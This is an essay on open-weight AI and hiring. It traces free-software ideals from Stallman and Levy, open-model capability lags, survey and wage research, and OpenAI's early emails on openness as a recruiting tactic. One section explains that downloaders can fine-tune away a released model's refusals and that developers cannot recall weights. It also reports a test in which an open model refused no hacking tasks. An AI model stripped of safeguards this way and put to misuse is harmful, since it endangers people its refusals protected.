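# Open-source AI as a way to recruit developers, and the free-software ideas behind it

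## Free software, open source and open-weight models

Several companies that build large AI models publish them for anyone to download. They do this for various reasons, including hiring, because many skilled engineers want to do work that outsiders can see, use and build on. Some of those engineers believe that people should control the software they run, an idea that comes from the free-software movement and is decades older than today's AI. The movement's views about power over computing often conflict with those of people who work on AI safety.

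Free software is software that every user may run, study, change and share, and its advocates defend those permissions on the grounds of users' freedom. Open-source licences give much the same permissions, but their advocates usually defend them on practical grounds. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are publicly available. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers its owner controls, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service.

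### From a habit to a duty

In the 1970s, programmers at a few American universities routinely shared their code. Richard Stallman, who worked at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw this practice end. In *Why Programs Should be Shared*, a text from a file dated May 1983, Stallman (1983) recalled that five years earlier people could count on MIT and its peers to share any useful program. He complained that the universities had since started to act like software houses. *When Hackers Were Heroes*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Stallman's own colleagues had left to build and sell specialised workstations.

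On 27 September 1983 Stallman announced GNU, a replacement for the Unix operating system that everyone would be free to use. In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) used the golden rule to turn sharing from a laboratory custom into an obligation: a person who likes a program must share it with others who like it. He therefore could not in good conscience sign a software licence or a nondisclosure agreement. He also used the message to recruit, warning that the salary would not be high and asking for people for whom "knowing they are helping humanity is as important as money". The movement therefore offered open work as partial compensation for low pay in its first public document.

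The exact principles came later. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms, numbered from zero:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of your modified versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The numbering starts at 0 because the list had only three freedoms around 1990, and the freedom to run the program was added later, when it became clear that it needed stating. It was put first because it was considered more basic than the others. Any person or organisation may run the program for any kind of job without telling the developer, and only the user's purpose matters. "Free" refers to liberty, so a distributor may charge for copies, and a licence that rules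 out commercial use does not qualify as free.

The GNU Project considers any program that doesn't give users the four freedoms unethical. It argues that if users do not control a program, the developer controls the program and, through it, the users, which makes the program "an instrument of unjust power". The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes copyleft, the movement's legal tool against this. Under copyleft, the author keeps the copyright and lets anyone copy and change the program, on condition that whoever redistributes it passes on the same freedoms. The GNU General Public License is the best-known copyleft licence.

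### The hacker ethic

Stallman spent his early career in the hacker culture that the journalist Steven Levy described in *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984), published a year after the GNU announcement. The book describes the students who gathered around an early MIT computer from the late 1950s. "Hacker" meant an obsessive and inventive programmer, with no suggestion of crime. Levy summarised their shared beliefs in six tenets: access to computers should be unlimited; all information should be free; people should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation; hackers should judge one another by their hacking, not by degrees, age, race or position; a computer can produce art and beauty; and computers can change lives for the better.

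The distrust of authority followed from the first two tenets. Hackers learned by taking systems apart and improving them, but bureaucracies obstructed their access to the information and machine time they needed. Levy's hackers thought that officials in companies, governments and universities hid behind arbitrary rules and used them to "consolidate power". Their main example was IBM, where only approved operators touched the machines in its computing centres while everyone else handed in punched cards and waited. The hackers' complaint about access to computers grew into a general theory of how to run things, in which nobody gave orders and anyone who found a flaw could fix it without asking.

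Levy compiled his list as an outsider, and by his own account the hackers issued no manifestos and didn't debate these ideas much. The column in Communications of the ACM notes, as Levy had, that the Department of Defense, a very centralised patron, paid for the AI laboratory where this decentralised, anti-authoritarian culture flourished, and that the hackers were mystified when protesters against the Vietnam War appeared outside. None of the six tenets deals with what a stranger might do with a shared tool, which mattered little when the tool was a routine for printing decimal numbers.

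Levy ended his book with Stallman, whom he called the last of the true hackers. That label now looks wrong, since free software went on to run much of the internet, but Levy was right to trace the GNU project back to the MIT hackers.

### The split of 1998

Early in 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code, and a group of free-software developers and sympathisers met in California to take advantage of the announcement. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which grew out of that effort, dates the label "open source" to a strategy session on 3 February.

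Participants explain the new name differently. Christine Peterson, who coined it, was executive director of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *The origin of the term 'open source'*, she wrote that "free software" made newcomers think of price, and she denied that its politics were the problem. Eric Raymond, a developer who took part, wrote in *The Origins of 'Open Source'* that the group needed "in effect a marketing campaign". Stallman is more critical in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*. He says that talk of ethics made some people uneasy, so the leaders of open source kept quiet about it to win over business. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because executives could both misread the word "free" and dislike talk of ethics, and the new name addressed both problems.

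The free-software and open-source camps kept almost the same programs and licences. Stallman says they differ in how they react when a company makes an excellent program and keeps the code secret. A pure open-source enthusiast is surprised that it works so well and asks for a copy, while a free-software activist turns it down and supports a project to write a free replacement. The activist's concern is freedom rather than the program's quality.

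Recruiters at AI companies encounter the same difference. Two candidates may both have spent years on open-source projects and both ask whether they will be able to publish. If a closed competitor has better models and more computing power, a candidate who values openness for its practical benefits may well go there. One who values it on principle has a reason to stay away that a better offer can't easily overcome.

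### What changes with a model

A programmer writes source code, and a compiler turns it into something a machine can run. Anyone who has the source can read what the program does and edit it. To make a large AI model, developers collect vast amounts of data, write training code and run it on thousands of chips. This produces a file of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, that nobody wrote by hand or can read like source code.

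The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. A model's weights only partly fit this definition. People who have the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, which is how most outsiders adapt a model. But anyone who wants to know what the model learned from, or to rebuild it with different data, also needs the training data and code. People still disagree about how much of this a developer must publish for a model to count as "open source".

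In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who works on open models, reserves "open source" for models that come with weights, training data and code, such as Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the non-profit laboratory Ai2. The better-known families are open-weight only: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia has published much, but not all, of the data.

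Few prominent releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe. That result describes the models most people use, but the same review opens with a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

A model's licence can also fall short of the open-source standard. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and called it open source, its terms required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the director of the Open Source Initiative, who replied that the model was not open source at all. Critics call it "open-washing" when a company gains the reputation that goes with openness without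 meeting the standard. This loose use of the term matters for recruitment because reputation is a large part of what a company hoping to attract engineers gains from openness.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Three terms from the debate about AI safety help explain the consequences of a release. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its makers or users intend. Misuse means deliberately using a capable system to cause harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers. Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments control advanced AI and what it makes possible.

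Published weights are a partial answer to the last of these, because people can run the model without its maker's permission, but how much they help is doubtful. Osborne notes the argument that releases do little to redistribute power while chips, data, talent and computing infrastructure stay in few hands. Publishing weights also makes misuse harder to control. The developer can't watch for abuse on other people's machines, close an account, correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model, as the owner of a closed model can. It can delete its own download page, but anyone who already has the file can upload it again.

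People who download a model can also undo part of its alignment work. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but further training can weaken or remove this behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges that open weights have benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also notes that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that its developer cannot recall it. Some models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given.

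Free-software advocates value this permanence because it protects users if a company changes its mind. The GNU Project's definition requires the freedoms to be "permanent and irrevocable" as long as the user does nothing wrong, so software is not free if its developer can revoke the licence at will.

The free software definition has a passage about ordinary programs that also fits refusals. Code that "arbitrarily rejects certain meaningful inputs" does not violate the freedom to run the program, because users may remove the "arbitrary nuisance code" and share the result. Applied to a model, this would let a developer train in any refusals it liked and let every user remove them. Free-software advocates can tolerate the refusals because users can remove them, but that removal is what worries people concerned about misuse. An ordinary security hole is easier to deal with because most users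 want the fix and install it, while a person who removed a model's refusals on purpose will not install an update that restores them.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

How much a release matters depends on how capable the model is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, about three months more than the Chinese Kimi model.

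These numbers depend on the date they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The comparison also leaves out models that the closed laboratories have built but not released, so open models are probably further behind the strongest models in existence.

Other measurements are roughly similar. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by four months on average since January, up from its estimate of about three months in October 2025. Raschka's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days. The delay has stayed at a few months for about two years, while both open-weight and closed models have become far more capable. Open-weight models also have weaknesses that the average doesn't show. Mozilla found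 closed models clearly ahead in professional knowledge work and in retrieving details from very long documents.

The estimated lag is somewhat longer for hacking, the ability that matters most for misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on Epoch AI's own index. AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither finished the hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. It treats the gap as advance notice of when a capability will become available without the protections that closed developers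 can apply.

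## Why programmers value openness, and what that is worth to an employer

Stallman's 1983 announcement offered programmers the satisfaction of helping humanity in place of a high salary. An AI company that publishes its models can make a milder version of the same offer, and some engineers will accept it, which helps the company hire and keep staff. Since the early 2000s, economists have studied how large this effect might be, mostly among open-source programmers and research scientists. Their results apply only partly to AI laboratories, because leading AI researchers can command far higher pay.

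### Four ways a release can help with hiring

Some engineers like working in the open and will accept less pay for it. They may enjoy seeing strangers build on their work, or they may think, as Stallman does, that it is wrong to withhold software from its users. An employer that works in the open can hire them for less than a closed competitor would have to offer. Labour economists call the difference a compensating differential, the extra pay that makes up for something a job lacks.

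Published work also builds a reputation that an engineer can take to the next job, as the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued about open source in 2002. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) summarises their argument as saying that programmers contribute as long as the benefits exceed the costs, and that some of the benefits come later. Future employers can judge a programmer's ability from good code in a public project, since anyone can read the code and the archived debates about it. An engineer at a closed company may have little to show beyond a job title and a reference.

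Outsiders who already use a company's code are easier to hire because they have learned it in their own time and their contributions show their skill. The TODO Group, a network for people who run companies' open-source programmes, advises employers in its recruiting guide to look for candidates among the top contributors to projects the employers already use. Hiring contributors saves money on searching and training, whether or not they accept lower pay.

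That saving is probably smaller for a model than for ordinary software. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which many people gathered around a new model, used it as a tool and soon left for a newer one. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model learns how to adapt it, but a laboratory also needs people who can train a model from scratch, and they can learn little about that from the weights alone.

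Finally, releasing a strong model makes a company's promise of openness more believable. Any recruiter can tell candidates that they will be able to publish, and candidates can't test that promise before they join. A release gives competitors something to copy and lets customers run the model without paying, and a company that planned to keep its work secret would be less willing to accept this. Candidates therefore have some reason to believe a company that has released a strong model, although it can still keep its next one closed.

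### When a candidate takes the open job

Suppose a candidate has two offers, one from a company that releases its models and one from a company that doesn't, and the jobs are otherwise alike. She takes the open job if

w_open + v + r > w_closed

Here w_open and w_closed are the yearly salaries, v is the yearly pay she would give up for openness itself, and r is the career value of doing visible work, spread over the years she stays. Both v and r vary by person, and v can be negative for someone who finds publishing a chore.

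In a hypothetical case, the closed company offers a programmer $500,000 and the open one offers $400,000. If she values openness at $70,000 (v) and the career benefit at $50,000 (r), the open job is worth $520,000 to her and she takes it. For an equally good colleague with the same career prospects who values openness at $20,000, the open job is worth $470,000, so the colleague goes to the closed company. When the pay gap is $100,000, ordinary differences in how strongly programmers believe in openness can decide where they work.

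If the closed company offers $5 million and the open one $1 million, the same v and r total $120,000, or 3 percent of the gap. This may understate v, since people with a lot of money can afford to give up more of it. But even if the candidate would sacrifice a fifth of the closed salary, or $1 million a year, r would have to exceed $3 million a year. It might be that high for someone who plans to start a company and needs investors to know her work. Otherwise, unless the open employer raises its offer, it can win only people who would refuse the closed job at almost any salary. If it matches the closed salary, any positive v + r is enough.

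Doubt about whether the company will stay open also raises the salary a candidate requires. In the case with the $100,000 gap, the candidate would have accepted anything above $380,000 from the open company. If she thinks there is only an even chance that it will go on publishing, v and r together are worth $60,000 to her instead of $120,000. The lowest salary she would accept rises to $440,000, so she would reject the offer of $400,000. Past releases help with recruitment partly by reducing this doubt.

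The career value r causes trouble later, because competitors can see the engineer's work too. Suppose that after two years closed companies offer her $600,000, and she is so well known that further publicity is worth only $10,000 a year to her. The open job at its old salary is now worth $480,000 to her. The open company must pay more than $520,000 to keep her, which is more than the closed company offered at the start. In the TODO Group's guide, Guy Martin, then head of open source at the software company Autodesk, calls open source a "double-edged sword" for employers. His answer to poaching is a culture that people want to stay in, which in this formula means relying on v.

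If openness leads 200 engineers to each accept $100,000 less than a closed company would pay them, their employer saves $20 million a year. That could matter a great deal to a research institute with little to sell, but it would not justify a release that cost a large company hundreds of millions in lost sales. The saving also depends on how many people the company needs. If only 50 good candidates value openness at $100,000 a year, a company hiring 200 must pay the other 150 more.

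### What programmers give as their reasons

Lakhani and Wolf ran the best-known survey of why people contribute to free and open-source software. In October 2001 and April 2002 they emailed developers of projects on SourceForge, a site that hosted such software, and about a third replied. The final sample had 684 respondents from 287 projects. Their average age was 30, 97.5 percent were men, and about 40 percent were in some sense paid for the work. Each could choose up to three reasons for contributing to one project.

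| Reason for contributing | All | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Needs the code for work | 33.8% | 19.3% | 55.7% |
| Believes source code should be open | 33.1% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Needs the code outside work | 29.7% | 37.0% | 18.9% |
| Feels obliged to give something back | 28.6% | 29.6% | 26.9% |
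| Likes working with the team | 20.3% | 21.5% | 18.5% |
| To enhance professional status | 17.5% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| Dislikes proprietary software and wants to defeat it | 11.3% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| To enhance reputation among open-source developers | 11.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% |

About a third of respondents named the belief that source code should be open as a reason for contributing. It ranked behind enjoyment and learning, almost level with needing the code for work, and well ahead of professional status. Only about one in nine wanted to defeat proprietary software, which is closer to Stallman's position. Lakhani and Wolf also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. Among the 19 percent who contributed mainly out of obligation and principle, 64 percent said code should be open.

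These rankings can mislead an employer. Intellectual stimulation ranked first, but developers can also find fascinating problems and learn a great deal in a closed laboratory. Enjoyment and learning add to v only to the extent that working in the open increases them. However, someone who believes that code should be open loses something by joining a closed company. That belief had a share of only a third, but it may matter more for recruitment than its rank suggests.

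Paid contributors named the belief that code should be open nearly as often as volunteers did, and the difference was not statistically significant. That is encouraging for a company that hopes to employ people who hold this belief, since these respondents evidently saw no conflict between it and a salary. Seventeen percent of the whole sample even worked on their projects during office hours without their supervisor's knowledge. But Lakhani and Wolf found that the belief was not significantly associated with longer weekly hours on a project. A sense of creativity had the largest effect, followed by being paid and liking the team.

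The survey's low figure for professional status doesn't refute Lerner and Tirole. They count better skills as a delayed benefit alongside career advancement, and 41 percent of respondents named skills. People may also be more willing to tell a researcher that they enjoy the work than that they want a better job.

Belenzon and Schankerman (2015) avoided this problem in *Motivation and sorting of human capital in open innovation* by inferring motives from which projects developers joined and what they contributed. Developers sorted themselves strongly by how open a project's licence was. The pattern pointed to important roles for intrinsic motivation, reputation and signalling to employers, and a smaller one for reciprocity. Developers' behaviour therefore supports career motives more strongly than the SourceForge survey did, and provides less support for the wish to pay back a debt, which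 29 percent of respondents had claimed. The sorting by licence suggests that a model released under restrictive terms will attract fewer of these developers than one released under a standard open-source licence. However, volunteers can switch projects easily, so the study can't show how many would turn down a paid job over a licence.

In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), Gerosa and colleagues put questions from three early surveys, including Lakhani and Wolf's, to 242 open-source contributors. They found that motives had shifted as open source matured, so it would be a mistake to apply percentages from 2001 directly to an AI laboratory in 2026. Individuals' motives also changed as they went on contributing. An engineer who came to open source to learn may stay for other reasons, so an employer can't treat v as fixed on the day of hiring.

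These motives also overlap. Osborne's literature review lists Stewart and Gosain's 2006 work on ideology in open-source teams as evidence for ideology, reputation, altruism and learning. In a community that admires sharing, someone who shares on principle also gains a reputation, so an observer will struggle to tell which of the two kept the person working.

### What scientists give up in pay

Research on scientists bears more directly on pay, because companies differ in whether they let researchers publish. A simple comparison of salaries across companies would be misleading, because firms that allow publication may also hire better scientists and pay them more, which would make openness appear to raise pay.

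In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared multiple job offers made to the same scientist, which held ability constant. He found that jobs with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, as one would expect if researchers have what he calls a "taste" for science. He also identified a way that openness could raise pay, since a firm that takes part in open science may hear sooner about discoveries it can sell and may share the gains with its staff. The discount he observed is net of any such gains.

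Stern's method measures v and r together, since a scientist might accept less pay out of love of open science or in the hope of a better job later. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, tried to separate these motives. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest wage they would accept at firms that differed only in their publishing opportunities. The answers varied widely. Many scientists cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. The scientists' reasons for wanting to publish helped predict how much extra pay they would need to give it up, even after Sauermann and Roach controlled for how important publishing was to them.

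Sauermann and Roach write that employers may make a lasting saving on wages when they hire scientists who value open disclosure for its own sake. Scientists who accept lower pay to build a reputation may later want higher pay or leave, as in the example of the engineer who became well known.

They also found that more capable scientists wanted more money to give up publishing, because they cared about it more. A secretive firm could hire people who don't mind secrecy, but it might get a weaker team. This finding is the most useful one for an AI company that wants a few exceptional researchers. But it comes from a survey about hypothetical jobs in the life sciences, and it is easier to hold to a principle in a survey than when considering a real offer.

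In a later paper, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied the same trade-off among more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but others, as the title indicates, would not accept a lower salary in order to publish. An open employer therefore gains most when it can find the people who care about openness, and a public release helps because those people are likely to notice it and apply.

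Start-ups give a rough idea of how much pay able people will give up for other features of a job. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes research that followed more than 2,000 science and engineering PhDs for nearly a decade. High-ability graduates in start-ups earned roughly 20 percent less than their peers in established firms. Start-ups offer much besides openness, and many are not open at all, so this figure does not estimate v. Still, 20 percent of a $500,000 salary is $100,000, which equals the smaller gap in the example above, while 20 percent of $5 million is only $1 million of the $4 million gap.

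### What AI developers report

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included Meta's Llama, Ai2's OLMo and several volunteer efforts. Interviewees gave social, technical and economic reasons for openness, and the economic ones included recruitment and careers.

An interviewee from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, made the clearest statement about hiring, saying that the open-source strategy helped recruit top people who might otherwise prefer to work in industry. That is what the formula predicts for an employer that presumably can't match industry salaries. A developer at SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai bank, argued from reputation, saying that with a purely internal model, "no one will know how good your model is". An interviewee from Masakhane,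 a grassroots group working on African languages, pointed out that open work attracts the citations on which academic careers depend.

The study also includes an example of trained outsiders finding jobs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 volunteers built a language model called BLOOM. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full-time. Contributors later took the code and techniques they had developed to other organisations, including the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. Openness produced skilled and visible people, but Hugging Face had to share them with the rest of the industry.

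Linåker and colleagues picked their projects for variety and did not try to estimate how common each motive was. They show that some developers see openness as a recruiting tool, but not how many people it brings in or how much those people would otherwise have cost to hire. Interviewees who chose to build open models may also overrate the appeal of doing so.

A direct measurement would repeat Stern's comparison with AI researchers who hold offers from both an open and a closed laboratory. It would have to separate the freedom to publish papers from the release of weights, since a company can allow one without the other. It would also have to account for computing power, colleagues and share options, any of which could matter more to a researcher than the release policy. None of the studies described here did this, so they don't measure how much money an AI researcher would give up to see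 weights released, how many applicants a company gains by releasing a model, or how many of its staff stay because of it.

### Other business reasons to release

A company may release its work for reasons unrelated to hiring, so the release alone is weak evidence that it is trying to attract staff. Osborne studied 43 pieces of AI software whose owners had donated them to foundations run by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Maintainers of 16 projects answered his questionnaire, and he interviewed ten maintainers and two people from the foundations. All 16 respondents said that attracting new contributors was important. Wider adoption was important to 88 percent, the company's reputation to 75 percent, faster development to 69 percent and influence over industry standards to 63 percent.

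New contributors don't necessarily become employees, and they often appeal to a company because they aren't on its payroll. One maintainer said the company expected to benefit "from a community helping us achieve our own goals". Osborne lists hiring as one of several economic incentives, along with lower development costs and competitive advantage. The maintainers of Kedro, a tool developed by a consultancy, cited a more mundane reason, their clients' fear that nobody would look after the software if the team disappeared.

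Employees also sometimes push for openness themselves. Developers had driven the decision to donate software in 38 percent of the questionnaires, and managers had made it in 44 percent. A company may therefore donate software to satisfy its existing staff, which helps with retention even if no recruit hears of it. Osborne's sample is small, and he discloses that he worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor. Donating software also differs from publishing a model, though he expects several of the motives to apply to both, including reputation, adoption and lower costs.

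Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, examined models directly. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025, and scored each for openness on six points, such as its licence and how much its owner disclosed about the training data. They then asked what would make that degree of openness worthwhile to the owner. In their economic model, an owner opens a model further until

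cost of a little more openness = short-run gain + long-run gain

The owner of an open model gains in the short run from developers who adopt it and may buy related services. In the long run, the owner also learns from developers who adapt the model, find its faults and publish their methods, all of which can improve the next version. Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-run gain covers less than half the cost, and they attribute the rest to the long-run gain. An extra hundred outside developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the owner's next model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a statistically clear short-run benefit for only one of the four main owners, Qwen.

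Jamison and Yu also found that openness did less for a model's popularity as the model's quality increased. In their equation, the effect turns negative at a quality score of about 0.43, and the best model in the data scored 0.575. They suggest that the strongest models are too large for most people to run themselves, so users benefit less from being able to download them. If they are right, a company near the frontier has weaker commercial reasons to release its best model, and the case for doing so depends more on other benefits such as recruitment.

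The split between short-run and long-run gains is less certain than it sounds. Jamison and Yu couldn't observe the cost of openness, so they assumed each adopter was worth 2.5 units in the short run and chose cost figures that fitted the owners' actual decisions. They then estimated the short-run value of an adopter at about 0.03. They report that repeating the procedure until the assumed and estimated values agreed was numerically unstable. The link between outside developers and the next model's quality rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The data also exclude closed models, and therefore most of the companies that decided against release.

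Jamison and Yu's equations leave out hiring, but the long-run gain could still include a recruiting benefit. A popular open model attracts outside developers, some of whom may join the company and help improve its next model. The data would then show a larger community followed by a better model, the same pattern Jamison and Yu interpret as knowledge flowing in from outside.

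## OpenAI: openness promised to recruits and later withdrawn

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is an unusually well-documented case of how an employer decides to offer openness, whereas surveys and job offers can show only how much candidates value it. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the company in 2024, which made many of the founders' early emails public. In the emails, the founders discussed openness, pay and recruitment together, and one founder explained why OpenAI should share its work at first and share less later.

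### The launch offer

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested the project to Musk in May 2015. He wrote that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He thought they could hire many of the top 50 people in the field, pay them as a start-up would, and have a non-profit hold the technology on the world's behalf. In June he expected an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what to keep back. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule.

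The public announcement on 11 December left out these exceptions. OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI spread "as broadly and evenly" as possible. Musk made the political argument that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library, *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*). This resembles the free-software movement's worry about developers who control their users. But OpenAI promised nothing like the four freedoms, and encouraging researchers to publish is a weaker commitment than releasing every model.

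The founders wrote the announcement with recruits in mind. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told Musk in November that the message should appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". On 8 December, Musk said that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, he admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer and hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best in the field. Stallman had made much the same appeal for GNU in 1983. OpenAI's published announcement kept the hope but replaced the admission about pay with a phrase about difficult work.

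### What OpenAI paid

Brockman's offer letters that November listed a salary of $175,000. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He thought the mission motivated all of them but still proposed raising their pay. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding salary and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

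In February 2016 Brockman told Musk what several researchers earned or could earn elsewhere. Founding staff by then received $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock, which they could exchange for a yearly bonus of $125,000. New recruits got $175,000 and a performance bonus of about $125,000. Counting those bonuses in full gives this comparison:

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's package | OpenAI's package compared |
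|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 to $300,000 (DeepMind) | $400,000 | $100,000 to $150,000 higher |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook, verbal offer) | $400,000 | $850,000 lower |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000 | $500,000 lower |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, mostly in stock (Google) | $400,000 | $365,000 lower |

Schulman and Zaremba were founding members, while OpenAI was still trying to hire Tulloch and Goodfellow. If Facebook's offer was firm, Zaremba gave up about two-thirds of what he could have earned. In Wired's April 2016 profile of OpenAI, he called the rival offers "borderline crazy" and said they had pushed him towards OpenAI. Wired described the attraction as the chance to do research without product deadlines, and said OpenAI would eventually share most or all of that research. A sacrifice of $850,000 a year is far more than the $120,000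 in the earlier example, but it can't all count as the value of openness, because Zaremba was also choosing a non-profit, a particular group of colleagues and a famous backer, Musk. Brockman later testified that Musk attracted some candidates and put others off.

Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about such a large pay cut. Brockman asked whether OpenAI should hold firm and tell him to join only if he was excited enough to take it. Musk answered, "Let's go higher", and said he would accept whatever it took to bring in the best people. OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, which The New York Times reported on in 2018, shows that it paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million, and Goodfellow more than $800,000 although he had joined only in March. Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times larger. Goodfellow took no obvious cut, and he went back to Google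 in 2017. OpenAI's openness may have got these people to consider a new laboratory, but OpenAI still had to pay the most sought-after of them a lot.

### Sutskever's email of 2 January 2016

Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents emailed Musk to congratulate him on a rocket landing. The writer had seen the founders praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The email linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had published in December. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

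Sutskever summarised the essay as arguing that if AI improves very suddenly at some point (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that open-sources everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute any of this, and concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

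He then wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever's email is better evidence of a recruiting motive than most companies provide. An executive who praises openness in an interview may be trying to impress candidates, but Sutskever was writing privately to people who already agreed with him. He had also just been recruited from Google himself. The email shows that OpenAI's research director believed openness helped with hiring, but it doesn't establish whether it did.

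Sutskever named no other benefit of sharing, such as faster science, scrutiny by outsiders or the wide distribution of power that OpenAI had promised in public. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic, but a hurried email about a particular danger, to readers who already knew the other arguments, is too little evidence for that. Sutskever did clearly see openness as a strategy to drop when circumstances changed, a view that followers of Stallman, who wanted lasting freedoms, could not have shared.

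When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted this email to show that he had understood the plan. The quotation in the body of its post stops after the words about not sharing the science, just before the clause on recruitment. OpenAI released the full email at the same time, so it did not conceal the clause, but anyone who read only the body saw the safety argument without the hiring motive.

OpenAI told outsiders in its first years that it might publish less. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for Wired's fact checker saying that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. On an early "About" page, from when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI wrote that it would not keep information private "for private benefit", but expected eventually to create formal processes for withholding technologies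 that raised safety concerns. A careful applicant could have learned that openness had a safety exception, but OpenAI had ruled out commercial secrecy on the same page.

### From the charter to GPT-4

Competition gave OpenAI another reason to publish less. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not seriously compete with Google. He wrote that continuing to do research in the open might even be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a scale OpenAI couldn't match. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman and called it exactly right.

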